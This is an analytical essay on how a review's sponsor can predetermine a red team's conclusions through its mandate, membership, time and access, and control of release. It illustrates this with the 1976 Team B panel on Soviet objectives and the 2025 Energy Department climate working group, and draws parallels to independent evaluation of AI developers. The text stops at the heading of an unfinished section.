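# How terms of reference, member selection and sponsor control can decide a red team's conclusions

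## What a red team is and how its sponsor can decide the result

A red team is a group that challenges a plan, an estimate or a policy from the standpoint of an adversary or a critic, to find weaknesses before events expose them. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and companies all use red teams. The sponsor is the person or body that commissions the review and receives its result, and is often also the party under review. The sponsor normally writes the terms of reference, which set out the review's questions, scope, powers, timetable and form of report. The scope is the dates, systems and questions that the reviewers may examine.

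These arrangements give the sponsor a good deal of power over the conclusion. Suppose a homeowner who wants to sell hires a surveyor to reassure buyers. The owner picks a surveyor known for lenient reports, asks him only whether the roof is sound, gives him twenty minutes with the loft locked, and keeps the right to decide whether buyers see the report. Even if the surveyor is entirely honest, buyers will hear that the roof looks fine, or hear nothing, whatever state the house is in. A review is captured when its design makes one conclusion much more likely whatever the evidence shows, even if every member is honest.

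The owner controlled the red team's question, its membership, its time and access to information, and the release of its findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same controls in AI testing, where the leading developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees.

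### Where red teaming came from

Accounts of red teaming usually trace it to the devil's advocate, a post Pope Sixtus V created in 1587 to argue against each candidate for sainthood. Micah Zenko, a policy researcher whose book *Red Team* (2015) is the standard popular account, said in The Parallax's interview *Why cybersecurity’s future may be in the hands of the devil’s advocate* that some of these proceedings lasted more than a century. John Paul II more or less abolished the post in the 1980s, which shows how easily the authority that hears a challenger can dispense with one. By Zenko's count, the Church then made more saints in thirty years than in the previous 1,800. The advocate may not have been the obstacle, since a pope who wanted more saints could also have sped up the cases in other ways.

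The name "red team" dates from the 1960s, when American defence analysts gamed out the responses of an adversary whose army was the Red Army. Military staffs had played such games for decades before that, and one of them is an early case of a sponsor deciding the result. In May 1942 the headquarters of the Japanese Combined Fleet spent four days testing its plan for the attack on Midway. As the Defense Science Board recounts in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the presiding officer, Rear Admiral Ugaki, set aside the umpires' rulings when they went against the Japanese side. Someone asked what the carrier force would do if enemy carriers appeared on its flank, as American carriers later did, but the reply was vague and nobody followed it up. Many officers left the game thinking that the plan underestimated the enemy, but did not say so.

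### What the practitioners' guides ask for

Practitioners agree that a red team needs distance from the people whose work it attacks, and they look to the sponsor to provide it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) asks the sponsor to set the "exam question", outline the scope, supply any authority the team needs and act on the findings. It recommends four to eight members, ideally six, with a mixture of subject experts and good analysts who do not know the field. It also warns that an unscrupulous user can employ a red team selectively for "hatchet jobs", and that a token challenge may be worse than none because it gives planners confidence in work that was never really tested.

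The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best". One typical cause of failure it listed was a team being "captured" by the bureaucracy, which a team can bring on itself by trying to work out what the sponsor really wants. The Board recommended "independence with accountability", and its clearest example is a US Navy programme that has looked for weaknesses in the country's missile submarines since the early 1970s. That programme had stable funding, detailed access to its target and freedom to criticise, and it answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management who could order changes. For reviews of a whole organisation, the Board wanted terms of reference broad enough to cover the real problem, and a sponsor who does not prejudice the team's thinking. It also warned against complete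 detachment, because it thought a team with too little contact becomes just another outside critic.

Zenko's *Red Team* sets out six principles. King's review says the most important is probably that "the boss must buy in"; another is that members should be as objective as outsiders while knowing the institution as insiders do. *Red Teaming for Program Managers* (Robbins, Clem and colleagues, 2007), a course from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, traces many of the biggest obstacles to decisions the manager makes: why the assessment is wanted, what the team must deliver, who performs it and how the results will be used. It suggests that a manager who is "not prepared for an extreme answer" may do better with another kind of assessment.

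This advice is sensible for a sponsor who wants an honest assessment, but it helps less against one who wants a particular answer, because that sponsor has the same powers.

### The four controls

The sponsor's control of the question comes first, since everything else follows from it. If a ministry asks a panel how fast a rival's weapons programme is growing, the panel will report a rate of growth, even if the disputed point was whether the programme is growing at all. The inquiry then assumes growth without anyone having argued for it. The members can answer carefully and truthfully and still lend their authority to an assumption they never examined. Sponsors often do this unintentionally. Zenko reports in *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners* that senior leaders will let a red team examine workflow and structure but resist when it examines the underlying vision and assumptions.

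A narrow scope can have the same effect by leaving things out. In his interview with The Parallax, Zenko complained that companies often limit tests of their computer security so tightly that the tests are pointless. A narrow test becomes a problem when somebody cites it as a broad one. A Council on Foreign Relations review of Zenko's book quotes a security researcher, Alan Paller, on a US government service that checked companies' networks for a small subset of possible weaknesses. He said a company that passed also got a "get out of jail free card", because it could say that the government had checked it. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a finding should apply only to what the evaluators examined, and that the record should state what they left out and how that limits the conclusion.

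A sponsor can also decide the result by choosing the members. People who have written on a subject usually have a view of it, so a sponsor who reads their work can predict what they will conclude without speaking to them. This happened with Team B, the 1976 panel whose members were chosen for their views. Members of such a panel do not have to distort the evidence. They can interpret it as they always have, with no colleague there who would interpret it differently. On a panel of six, the sponsor needs only four such members for a majority.

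Payment also gives the sponsor control, because a reviewer who hopes for another contract has a reason to be agreeable even if the sponsor never mentions one. *Outsider Oversight (2022)*, a study of how to audit AI systems, argues that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, or a central fund should pay for the work, because nondisclosure agreements, financial conflicts and competition for business may compromise auditors hired by technology companies.

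A sponsor can also pick members who are not equipped for the job. The excerpt from Zenko's book in WBUR's *Succeeding By 'Thinking Like The Enemy'* (2015) describes how the CIA's detention and interrogation programme was assessed after 2001 by the officers who ran it and by contractors with a financial interest in it. They judged it highly effective. The National Security Adviser and the Senate intelligence committee both asked for something like a red team, but senior CIA officials never ordered one. The agency later acknowledged that the only external analysis had relied on two reviewers. One admitted he lacked the expertise, and the other noted he lacked the information.

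The second reviewer's problem illustrates the sponsor's third control, which is over time and access to information. A reviewer with a fortnight and a set of briefing slides can check whether the sponsor's claims are consistent with one another, but checking whether they are true takes raw data, people to question and time to follow up their answers. Without these, the report tends either to repeat the sponsor's account or to state that the reviewers found no evidence of a problem. That statement will be accurate, but readers will probably take it as reassurance even though the reviewers had little chance of finding anything. The Defense Science Board remarks in passing that the level of access can serve as a "control variable" in red teaming, and a sponsor can use it as one. In AI, Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have restricted evaluators' access to details of their models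 and demanded very short turnarounds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management (2026)*, a survey of the field, cites research suggesting that testers who see only a model's outputs miss some of its risks.

The last control is over release, meaning the power to approve, edit, redact, delay or withhold the report. Sponsors usually justify redaction, the removal of material from the published version, by citing national security or trade secrets. These reasons are often real, but an outsider cannot tell whether a redacted passage held a secret or a criticism. Withholding is even harder to detect. If ten products each receive an honest review and the sponsors publish only the three favourable ones, the public sees no unfavourable results. A reviewed party can produce the same distortion if it has a right of silent exit, which lets it leave a review before publication without the public knowing.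 Release control can also affect what reviewers write, because those who expect the sponsor to edit or withhold a harsh finding may soften it themselves. That would be one form of the self-inflicted capture that the Defense Science Board had in mind.

Sponsors often hold several of these controls at once. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites studies of early AI audits which found that many assessments described as external were hybrids, in which the developer selected and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and might be able to veto publication of a bad result. But a sponsor can also give up one control and keep another. In September 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their laboratories with privileges like those of employees, which appears to give the evaluators a lot of access. Kalkar and colleagues note that disputes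 over publishing findings already threaten the independence of those evaluations.

### Why imbalance and narrow scope are not enough

Lopsided panels and short lists of questions are not reliable signs of capture, because good red teams have both. The devil's advocate argued only against the candidate, while somebody else argued in favor and the Church decided. A red team that gave equal time to the plan's merits would not be doing its job. Every review also needs limits. The Sandia course tells managers to set bounds that suit the budget and timetable, and the Defense Science Board warns against a mandate too broad to carry out.

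Even withholding information from a red team can be good design. The Board describes a long-running exercise in which the US missile defence programme gave about half a dozen young officers and civilian engineers no classified information and asked them to devise ways of defeating its systems. They used commercial software and ordinary machine tools, and several of their devices worked in flight tests. The programme withheld the information to learn what an unsophisticated enemy could do. The same restriction would have been a serious fault if the group had failed and the sponsor had presented that failure as proof that no enemy could defeat the system.

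So a test for capture has to check both whether the same design would have allowed the opposite conclusion and whether the sponsor presents the result as one side's brief or as a balanced finding.

To judge whether a review's design decided its result, a reader can ask what would have happened if the evidence had pointed the other way. Would the terms of reference have allowed the members to say so? Was any member likely to think it? Would they have had the time and documents to discover it, and would the public have read their findings? One firm "no" may be enough to show that the design decided the result. Nobody can rerun a review, so the answer is a judgement, often one of degree, and it has to rest on records such as the mandate, the members' earlier writings, the dates and the publication rules.

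The question about presentation separates capture from advocacy. A review designed so that it could reach only one answer produces an advocate's brief, which is useful to a decision-maker who knows what it is and hears the other side. It does harm when it is presented as the considered view of independent experts. The test does not show whether the conclusion is correct in either case. A captured review may be right, by luck or because its sponsor was right, but its agreement adds very little to what the sponsor had already claimed. A review is also not captured merely because its sponsor liked the outcome.

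### Commissions and safety reviews

Many of the bodies where this problem arises are strategy commissions, advisory panels, safety committees and outside evaluators that do not call themselves red teams. The Defense Science Board's definition of the term covers most of them, because it includes devil's advocates, general advisory boards and other sources of independent judgement as well as teams that play the enemy. One of its examples is the 1998 commission on the ballistic missile threat under Donald Rumsfeld, which looked at the same data as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions. Congress created that commission by law, so the agencies whose estimates it disputed did not write its mandate.

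The Board chose the wide definition because all these groups challenge an organisation's established thinking. A more practical reason to treat them alike is that somebody has to write each group's mandate, choose its members, give it access to files and decide what to publish. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) limits some of these choices by setting rules on openness and balance for groups that advise federal agencies. Safety reviews at AI companies have mostly depended on the companies' consent. Some companies now write risk reports, in which they make a case for how much danger their own models pose, and may ask outsiders to check them. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)*, which proposes stricter outside checks, rates today's evaluators as dependent on company goodwill and aims to make their access and income secure whatever they find.

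If anything, the test is stricter for these bodies than for a military red team. A general who receives a red team's report knows he asked for an attack on his plan. But readers of a national commission's report, or of an outside review of a company's safety, generally expect a balanced finding, and few will check the terms of reference to see whether the finding could have been different.

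## Team B, 1976: a panel chosen for its views

In 1976 the US government gave three panels of specialists its secret intelligence on the Soviet Union and asked them to write assessments to compete with the official one. The name Team B now usually refers to one of them, a panel led by the Harvard professor Richard Pipes that studied what the Soviet leaders wanted. It concluded that they were seeking military superiority over the United States and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. The officials' planning letters and the minutes of Pipes's panel are now public, so it is possible to trace how each of the sponsors' choices bore on that conclusion.

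### The estimate and its critics

The official assessment was a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a national security question. Analysts from the CIA, the Defense and State Departments and the armed services drafted it together, and the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and coordinated the other agencies, issued it. Giordana Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE*, a history of how officials produced these estimates, describes drafters who pressed for an agreed text and moved unresolved disagreements into footnotes. The estimate of Soviet long-range nuclear forces came out every year, and officials used it to plan American forces, defend the Pentagon's budget and prepare for arms control talks.

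By 1976 people in Washington had been fighting over this estimate for about ten years, and Team B was not the first attempt to push it in a direction that suited somebody's policy. In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted evidence of a threat that would justify a missile defence system. He told Congress that a new Soviet missile, the SS-9, carried several separately aimed warheads or soon would, but the estimators refused to confirm it.

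The most persistent critic was the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent citizens who told the president how well the agencies were working. Its chairman, Anderson (1975), called the previous year's estimate "seriously misleading" in an August letter to President Ford, *Letter to Mr. President from George W. Anderson Jr. Admiral USN (Ret.)*. The estimators had thought it extremely unlikely that within ten years the Soviet Union could launch an attack that would prevent devastating American retaliation. The Board considered the evidence for this conflicting and often flimsy. Its examples were the accuracy of Soviet missiles, the safety of American submarines and the chances of American bombers getting past Soviet air defences. In each case it thought the danger might be greater than the estimators had allowed.

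Anderson asked for separate, competing analyses of the critical questions. His letter also proposed that the agencies make their best case that the country faced a serious problem and their best case that it did not. John Foster, a physicist on the Board, told Ford much the same in person that afternoon, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975). Team B included only the case for a serious problem. Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State and National Security Adviser, sympathised but doubted that anyone outside government knew enough to make the judgements. A note in the U.S. State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis* shows that he had told Ford that morning the Board was "overdoing" the matter a bit.

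The White House staff had drafted a directive for a trial on two technical subjects, anti-submarine warfare and missile accuracy, but William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, resisted. In his reply to Ford, which Carver (1975) circulated to the other agencies in *DCI Comments on NSC Staff and PFIAB Proposals*, Colby questioned how an ad hoc group could be more thorough than agencies with a large research programme behind them. Such a group could draw sharp scenarios of what the Soviets might build, but Colby held that an estimator also had to judge how likely each danger was, and he thought some critics missed or ignored this. He suggested that the Board first read the 1975 estimate, which was about to appear, and he persuaded Ford to wait.

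CIA officers met the Board on 4 December, and much of the argument was about tone. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, the nuclear physicist Edward Teller complains that a judgement about Soviet power conveyed "an insufficient degree of anxiety". Foster wanted the best and worst cases that the data would support. George Carver, Colby's deputy for the estimates, answered that the agencies could not give a policymaker only two extremes. The Board was divided. Leo Cherne defended several passages that Teller attacked, though he came to want best and worst cases too, and Robert Galvin, the head of Motorola, privately told a CIA officer that the new estimate was an excellent job. Even so, Galvin, Teller and Foster formed a committee to study the estimates, and in April 1976 the Board again asked for a competitive analysis.

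This time the Board got one. George Bush had replaced Colby, and Ford was facing a challenge from hard-liners in his own party, which Pulcini thinks is why Ford gave in. Carver drafted the ground rules as a letter for the Board to send to Bush, and Bush wrote "let her fly!!" on the covering note. The exercise thus had two sponsors, the Board and Bush, who as Director headed the agencies whose work the panels would attack.

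### The question

In *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*, Cherne gave the aim as generating possible alternative explanations of Soviet activities, capabilities and objectives from fragmentary evidence. This aim did not require the panels' alternatives to differ from the estimate in any particular direction. However, the letter listed Soviet objectives as a possible subject, alongside missile accuracy and low-altitude air defence. The 1975 draft directive had not included Soviet objectives.

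Pipes's panel had a narrower question to answer. In its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives: An Alternative View*, Team B (1976) described its mandate as determining whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and therefore more threatening, than the estimators believed. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a CIA commentary in the agency's files, gives the same purpose and traces the approach to the Board. Nobody asked the panel whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more modest. The panel was free to answer no to the question it was given, but that would only have left the estimate unchanged, not lowered it, whereas a yes would have raised it.

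It is not clear who narrowed the question. The CIA's released minutes, *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), record that Pipes told the members on 18 August that the Board had given them no fixed mandate, and that this was perhaps just as well. A week later he set them two tasks. The first was to see whether the data could support a different estimate of the threat and, if so, to argue for it as strongly as possible. The second was to criticise the methods behind the official estimates. He then took a written plan to Galvin, the Board's representative, who in early September agreed to both purposes and let the panel consider whether domestic politics had influenced the estimators. The members therefore wrote much of their own terms of reference, and were already drafting when Galvin approved them.

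In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence faulted the panel for spending much of its effort on estimates from earlier years. Bush and the Board had agreed that the panel would produce alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. The panel did depart from that agreement, but Galvin had approved at least some of the changes.

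### The members

The ground rules called for people with expert knowledge and security clearances who were not working on the estimate, but not for a range of opinion. Bush was to choose the members in consultation with Galvin's committee, so Teller and Foster, the estimate's harshest critics in the December meeting, had a say in who would reassess it.

Pulcini describes several members as well-known opponents of détente (the policy of easing tension with Moscow) and its arms control talks. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, had believed since the 1960s that the United States was losing ground. General Daniel Graham, as head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, had formally asked the administration to deal with the estimates' shortcomings. Anyone who knew their careers could have roughly predicted what they would write about Soviet intentions.

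At the meeting of 18 August the members agreed that their product would be a "lawyer's brief" and that the estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, including that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. They had not yet heard any briefings, and staff ordered the panel's basic library of documents only after the meeting. Some members had known these estimates for years and could reasonably arrive with criticisms of them, but whether the Soviet effort was defensive was one of the main questions the panel had to answer.

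Members repeatedly reached conclusions before they had been briefed. On 8 September, a week before the first outside expert was due, they were already presenting drafts on civil defence, mobile missiles and other subjects. General John Vogt read one on the Backfire, a Soviet bomber whose range was in dispute, and declared that the aircraft was clearly a strategic weapon, meaning one that counted in the nuclear balance with the United States.

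The members disagreed, mostly about what kind of threat the country faced. Graham said that the Soviets were building forces to fight a war and that deterrence was a fringe benefit. Vogt replied that they would rather avoid war and wanted forces strong enough to make the Americans reluctant to use nuclear weapons. When Paul Wolfowitz, later a senior Pentagon official, suggested that the Soviets might be concealing one missile capability, General Jasper Welch objected that they had little to gain by it. The released minutes record no member arguing that the official estimate had exaggerated the threat.

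The plan for checking the draft was unlikely to supply the missing view. Pipes's timetable provided for sending the draft to the members and possibly to three outsiders. One was Albert Wohlstetter, whose 1974 article had set off much of the criticism of the estimates. The other two, Teller and Foster, had helped to commission the work.

### Time, access and publication

The ground rules entitled every panel to all the information the official estimators had on its subject. Members of Pipes's panel could also request more documents and interview government staff.

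Team B had much less time than the official estimators, who were part of a standing research programme, and Pipes repeatedly reminded its members of this. Most of them offered between one and three days a week. The outside briefings were to take three days, with three sessions a day of at most 90 minutes each, and Pipes then had a week to draft a report of 20 to 25 pages. The two speakers from the air defence panel said at a joint meeting that there was too much data to evaluate in the time available, but that the agencies had not fully analysed it either. Pulcini reports that many in the intelligence agencies later blamed some of the panel's errors on the fact that it had seen the raw data only once.

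A tight schedule encourages people to fall back on what they already think, so Team B's schedule probably made the choice of members matter more. But it cannot explain which way the panel's conclusions leaned, since supporters of détente would have fallen back on the opposite opinions.

The sponsors also had formal control over publication. The reports were secret, and Bush was to send them to a few readers in one volume with the official analysis and each side's comments on the other. The panel wanted a much larger audience. On 2 December Pipes read the members a CIA memorandum that rejected declassification, and they discussed ways around it. Pipes considered writing articles without the classified material, or using the Freedom of Information Act, which Graham thought unrealistic. Nitze suggested separate papers at a lower level of classification. Wolfowitz worried that selective leaks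 would distort the report and discredit the team, and proposed publishing the part that contained nothing classified. They postponed the decision until they could talk to the Board.

Details then reached the press, most prominently in a New York Times article of 26 December, although Bush and Cherne had both forbidden leaks. The Senate committee could not establish who leaked them. It described the published versions as garbled and one-sided, and it rejected a press claim that the panel had turned the official estimate around by 180 degrees. Senator Gary Hart blamed people who favoured the panel, while Senator Malcolm Wallop called the suggestion that the panel had benefited "pure innuendo". The public therefore saw only one side of an argument that the ground rules were meant to present in full.

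### Three panels under one set of rules

This case is more useful than most because the other two B Teams had the same sponsors, ground rules, timetable and right to information. One studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the other low-altitude air defence. The Senate committee thought both had contributed constructively, with real give-and-take between them and the official analysts. It found little give-and-take with Pipes's panel on the broader issues, and concluded that the panel's composition had left the outcome "predetermined".

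All three reviews faced the Board's hostility to the estimates and a short timetable, but only the objectives panel's went wrong, so the cause was probably specific to that panel. The committee blamed the panel's membership and recommended that future outside reviews use groups "broadly representative in character".

The panels also had different subjects, so the choice of members may not explain why one debate went worse. At the joint meeting on 9 September, Roland Herbst of the missile panel said his group believed Soviet guidance instruments were better than the estimators thought, but he acknowledged that nobody had data on the guidance systems of two of the newest missiles. In a case like this, engineers on both sides can usually agree on what data is missing and what would settle the question. There was much less agreement about what would count as evidence of the Soviet leadership's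 ambitions, and a balanced panel might have had an equally fruitless argument with the CIA. The committee also criticised the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious B Team members, which could have spoiled the discussion whatever those members believed.

The technical panels did not reach more comforting conclusions either. Herbst's group thought Soviet missiles might be better than the estimate implied, and Charles Lerch of the air defence panel thought American bombers would have great difficulty getting through. The committee praised how these panels argued, but its public report does not describe their membership, so readers cannot check whether they were more balanced than Pipes's. The comparison is only suggestive, because there were just three panels and they differed in at least two important ways. To separate the effect of membership from that of subject,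 Bush would have needed a mixed panel on Soviet objectives, or a panel of known hawks on missile accuracy. The earlier views of Pipes's members and the wording of their question are stronger evidence that the design decided the result.

### Whether a one-sided panel is legitimate

Hart, a Democrat on the committee, wrote that the exercise was "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that agencies could already dissent from an estimate and often did, and that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than either the CIA or the State Department. He thought that bringing in outside experts with known views and a mandate to argue one position had stifled more balanced judgements.

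Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, also a Democrat, gave the best defence of the panel in his separate view in the report of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. He accepted that the panel represented one segment of opinion but thought this reasonable, because he saw its purpose as finding out why earlier estimates had been so misleading, and people who disagreed with the estimators were a natural choice for that. He compared it to a 1962 review of the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union was well ahead in missiles, for which one might have picked analysts who had doubted the gap. He also argued that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it biased, and that officials who draft by committee need somebody to attack the arguments they have grown comfortable with.

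Wallop, a Republican, wanted more exercises like Team B, with separate teams each making the best case the evidence allowed. He also asked whether "predetermined" meant that the members had written dishonest analyses. The word need not imply dishonesty, because honest members can also reach predictable conclusions.

Pipes's own account, *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth* (1986), places the episode in a larger change in American thinking. For some twenty years US policy had relied on mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because neither could survive it. Pipes's panel argued that the estimators had attributed this idea to Soviet leaders who did not share it, an error it called mirror-imaging. It said the estimators had relied on what satellites and other technical systems could measure and had neglected what Soviet officials wrote about strategy.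 Outsiders with strong opinions are well placed to make this kind of criticism because insiders tend not to notice assumptions they share. The Senate committee found some of the panel's criticisms valid and thought the 1976 estimate's discussion of Soviet objectives was too brief to be useful. Pulcini calls the exercise overtly politicised and its output biased, but credits it with a lasting effect on debates about method. The agencies considered how to use "soft" evidence and assess Soviet grand strategy as a whole.

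This defence has considerable merit, provided readers know they are reading an advocate's brief and also hear the other side. Bush's ground rules provided for much of this. Under them, the official analysts had to comment in writing, and neither side was to seek a compromise. The rules also called for a group of senior readers to judge the experiment, but a CIA progress note written after the panels had reported still listed that step as unfinished.

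Moynihan's argument is weaker where he assumes that the earlier estimates had been misleading. That was the point in dispute, and a panel of people who already believed it could not settle it by agreeing with one another. They could still supply arguments and evidence for readers to judge. The missile-gap comparison has a similar weakness. It shows that a sponsor might sometimes need a panel to argue that the official figures are too high, and nobody appointed one in 1976.

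The panel also described its work inconsistently. Its members had agreed among themselves to write a lawyer's brief. The introduction to their report disclosed the one-sided mandate but also claimed that they had tried to provide a "responsible, non-partisan evaluation". Readers of the secret volume could compare that claim with the official reply, which was not available to newspaper readers who heard that distinguished experts had found the CIA complacent. The same argument about one-sided panels returned in 2025 with the US Energy Department's Climate Working Group.

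### Who was right about the Soviet Union

The Senate committee did not try to say which side had judged the Soviet Union correctly. Wallop thought this was a fundamental flaw because the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy. He was right about estimates, but how the sponsors set up the panel is a separate question.

Moynihan proposed judging institutions and arguments by an objective standard, how well they had predicted events. In 1978 he thought the panel was meeting that standard. He said its views had gone from heresy to respectability, and the new Defense Secretary, Harold Brown, was describing a Soviet build-up that he found hard to explain by deterrence alone. Wallop added that the estimators had wrongly predicted first that the Soviets would not try to match the American number of missiles, and then that they would not greatly exceed it.

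Later evidence is less favourable to the panel. Lawrence Korb, an assistant secretary of defence under President Reagan, criticised it in the Los Angeles Times article *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*. He writes that the panel predicted the Soviets would have 500 Backfire bombers capable of striking the United States by 1984, but they had deployed 235. The panel also claimed that the Soviets were working on a submarine that would be very hard to detect, though it had found no evidence of one. Korb cites a 1989 review that found the CIA's annual estimates had themselves substantially overstated the Soviet threat. If so, the figures that the panel attacked as complacent were already too high. Korb opposed the whole Team B idea and chose his examples accordingly, but the Backfire forecast was more than double the actual number, which is a poor result by Moynihan's standard.

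The 1989 finding does not necessarily contradict Wallop, since the estimators could have guessed too low in the 1960s and too high later. One participant in the September 1976 joint meeting, whose name is redacted, said that periods of underestimation followed periods of overestimation, partly because of political pressure. A panel of people who had spent years objecting to low estimates was unlikely to notice if the estimates had become too high.

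Claims about Soviet intentions are harder to check than claims about bomber numbers. In 1995 a contractor completed a two-volume study drawing on interviews with former Soviet officials. The History News Network's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that the study found American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and understated Moscow's fear of an American first strike. In one account, Soviet leaders at a 1972 exercise heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens and destroy 85 per cent of their industry. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, reportedly trembled when asked to push a button, and wanted to know whether this was definitely an exercise. Officials looking back after the Soviet collapse had reasons to remember themselves as frightened rather than aggressive, so their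 testimony is somewhat less reliable. It is still evidence against the panel's belief that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war. It is weaker evidence against the claim that Soviet forces were preparing to fight one, because a government that expects to be attacked may prepare for war without being confident of winning.

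## The US Energy Department's Climate Working Group, 2025

In the spring of 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, recruited five well-known critics of mainstream climate assessments to review climate science. His department published their report on 29 July. The same day the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to withdraw its endangerment finding, the 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. US limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles depend on that finding. The proposal cited the report 22 times.

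Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued, and a court ordered the government to hand over the working group's records. Emails in those records show which of the four controls Wright and his officials used and which they gave up.

### A red team without a blue team

Proposals for a "red team" on climate science went back to at least 2017, when the head of the EPA suggested a "red team, blue team" exercise in which critics of mainstream climate science would take on scientists who accepted it. According to the Environmental Defense Fund and Union of Concerned Scientists' *Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Mandamus Relief* (2025), the Heartland Institute, an advocacy group that often disputes the scientific consensus, sent the agency a list of critics. It included four of the five people Wright later chose: John Christy and Roy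 Spencer of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, Judith Curry, who runs a weather forecasting company, and Steven Koonin, a former chief scientist of BP. The fifth was Ross McKitrick, a Canadian economist. Koonin was reportedly one of the main people behind another attempt to set up a red team at the agency in 2019.

The 2017 plan had two teams, so each side could have answered the other. Wright set up only the critics' team.

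Spencer wrote after publication that Wright had asked him to suggest authors and already had the other four on his list. Wright telephoned the members himself and had Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, assemble the group. Fisher then coordinated it from inside the department. Emails published online by the Environmental Defense Fund show that the White House resisted giving McKitrick, a foreigner, a contract until Wright called.

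Anyone who had read the five members' earlier work could have predicted roughly what they would write. Christy said in 2007 that he saw neither a developing catastrophe nor proof that people had caused most of the warming. Spencer said when the report appeared that climate change is "just not a 'crisis'". They disagreed about some of the science. In June Spencer complained that fellow sceptics were fawning over a calculation of carbon dioxide's warming effect that agreed with the mainstream models. But no member of the group held the mainstream view that warming is already a serious threat to people.

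### Who wrote the charge

Fisher opened the email discussion on 11 April, and the same day McKitrick sent round his own list of questions that needed answers. Koonin reorganised it for non-expert readers. The members therefore wrote the first draft of their own terms of reference, much as Team B had.

Officials then steered the authors. On 14 April Fisher quoted the passages of the Clean Air Act under which the EPA had made the endangerment finding, and called them the areas of inquiry "most relevant to the policymaking process". The Supreme Court had held in 2007 that carbon dioxide is an air pollutant under the Act. Fisher thought the ruling made no sense and said a scientific interpretation of the Act's definition of an air pollutant "could be very helpful". He also pointed out that benefits such as faster plant growth seemed to be within scope. He left the choice of topics to the authors,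 and Koonin warned the others not to judge a legal question, but an early draft still had a section on how carbon dioxide differs from other pollutants.

The nearest thing to a formal mandate came in an email from Fisher on 18 April. He wrote that the "exact charge" was to "provide an update on the science relevant to the EPA's endangerment determination". As worded, this left the conclusion open, since an update could have reported that the evidence of danger had grown stronger since 2009. In the same email, Fisher told the members that their summary would support a proposed rule on vehicle emissions, and that the EPA wanted the document to carry the Energy Department's name.

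McKitrick replied the next day that nobody had clearly explained what the department was asking the group to do, and he threatened to withdraw his material. Curry wanted an official statement of the task. As late as 6 May, Christy wondered whether a chapter on economics would be part of "whatever our overseers want".

The group's members had a clearer idea of what the report was for. On 19 April Spencer wrote that the most he could hope for was to raise enough "reasonable scientific doubt" to call the EPA's original reasoning into question. *Internal DOE Documents Confirm Climate Report Was Created to Justify Administration Policy* (Duffy, 2026) cites this as evidence that the decision came before the science. Philip Duffy, a climate scientist who worked in the Biden White House, wrote the article for the blog of one of the plaintiffs. Spencer was speaking only for himself, but the dates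 support Duffy's claim. In March, before the group started work, the EPA's Administrator, Lee Zeldin, announced that the agency would reconsider the finding and called this a dagger in the heart of "the climate change religion".

It is less certain who first asked for the report. A letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026) argues that the emails clearly show the EPA requested it, and quotes Fisher's remark about the department's name. But that remark shows only that the EPA wanted somebody else's name on the document. Wright was also committed to the project for his own reasons. Fisher told the members on 24 April that Wright would go ahead with a full report even if the EPA declined to use it.

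The authors' choice of topics also narrowed the report's scope. When Spencer proposed a title that mentioned risks to human health and welfare, Curry objected that "we hardly talk about health or welfare in the report". She was exaggerating, since the Act counts crops and weather as part of welfare, and the outline included a chapter on deaths from heat and cold. But health was half of what the EPA had to decide. Curry had earlier suggested giving the most space to the subjects the authors knew best. That was a sensible way for five people to divide the work, but it left gaps that a larger panel could have filled.

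### The deadline

The first deadline was 30 April, less than three weeks after Fisher's opening email. McKitrick and Fisher met Wright on 22 April and told him that the authors could not put their names to anything finished so quickly. Wright raised this with Zeldin, who was travelling with him that week. On 24 April Fisher announced a new deadline of 28 May and said the EPA had again agreed to wait for the report before issuing its proposal, and to use it. The extension therefore depended on the agency that planned to use the report. Before it was granted, Fisher had been ready to give the EPA an unsigned draft, even a rough one.

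The authors delivered on 27 May, after less than seven weeks, and the schedule affected what they wrote. Spencer advised the others to "stick to our strongest arguments, given the limited time available", and McKitrick looked through his own folders for passages to reuse. As with Team B, the rush probably made the choice of members matter more.

### Editing, review and release

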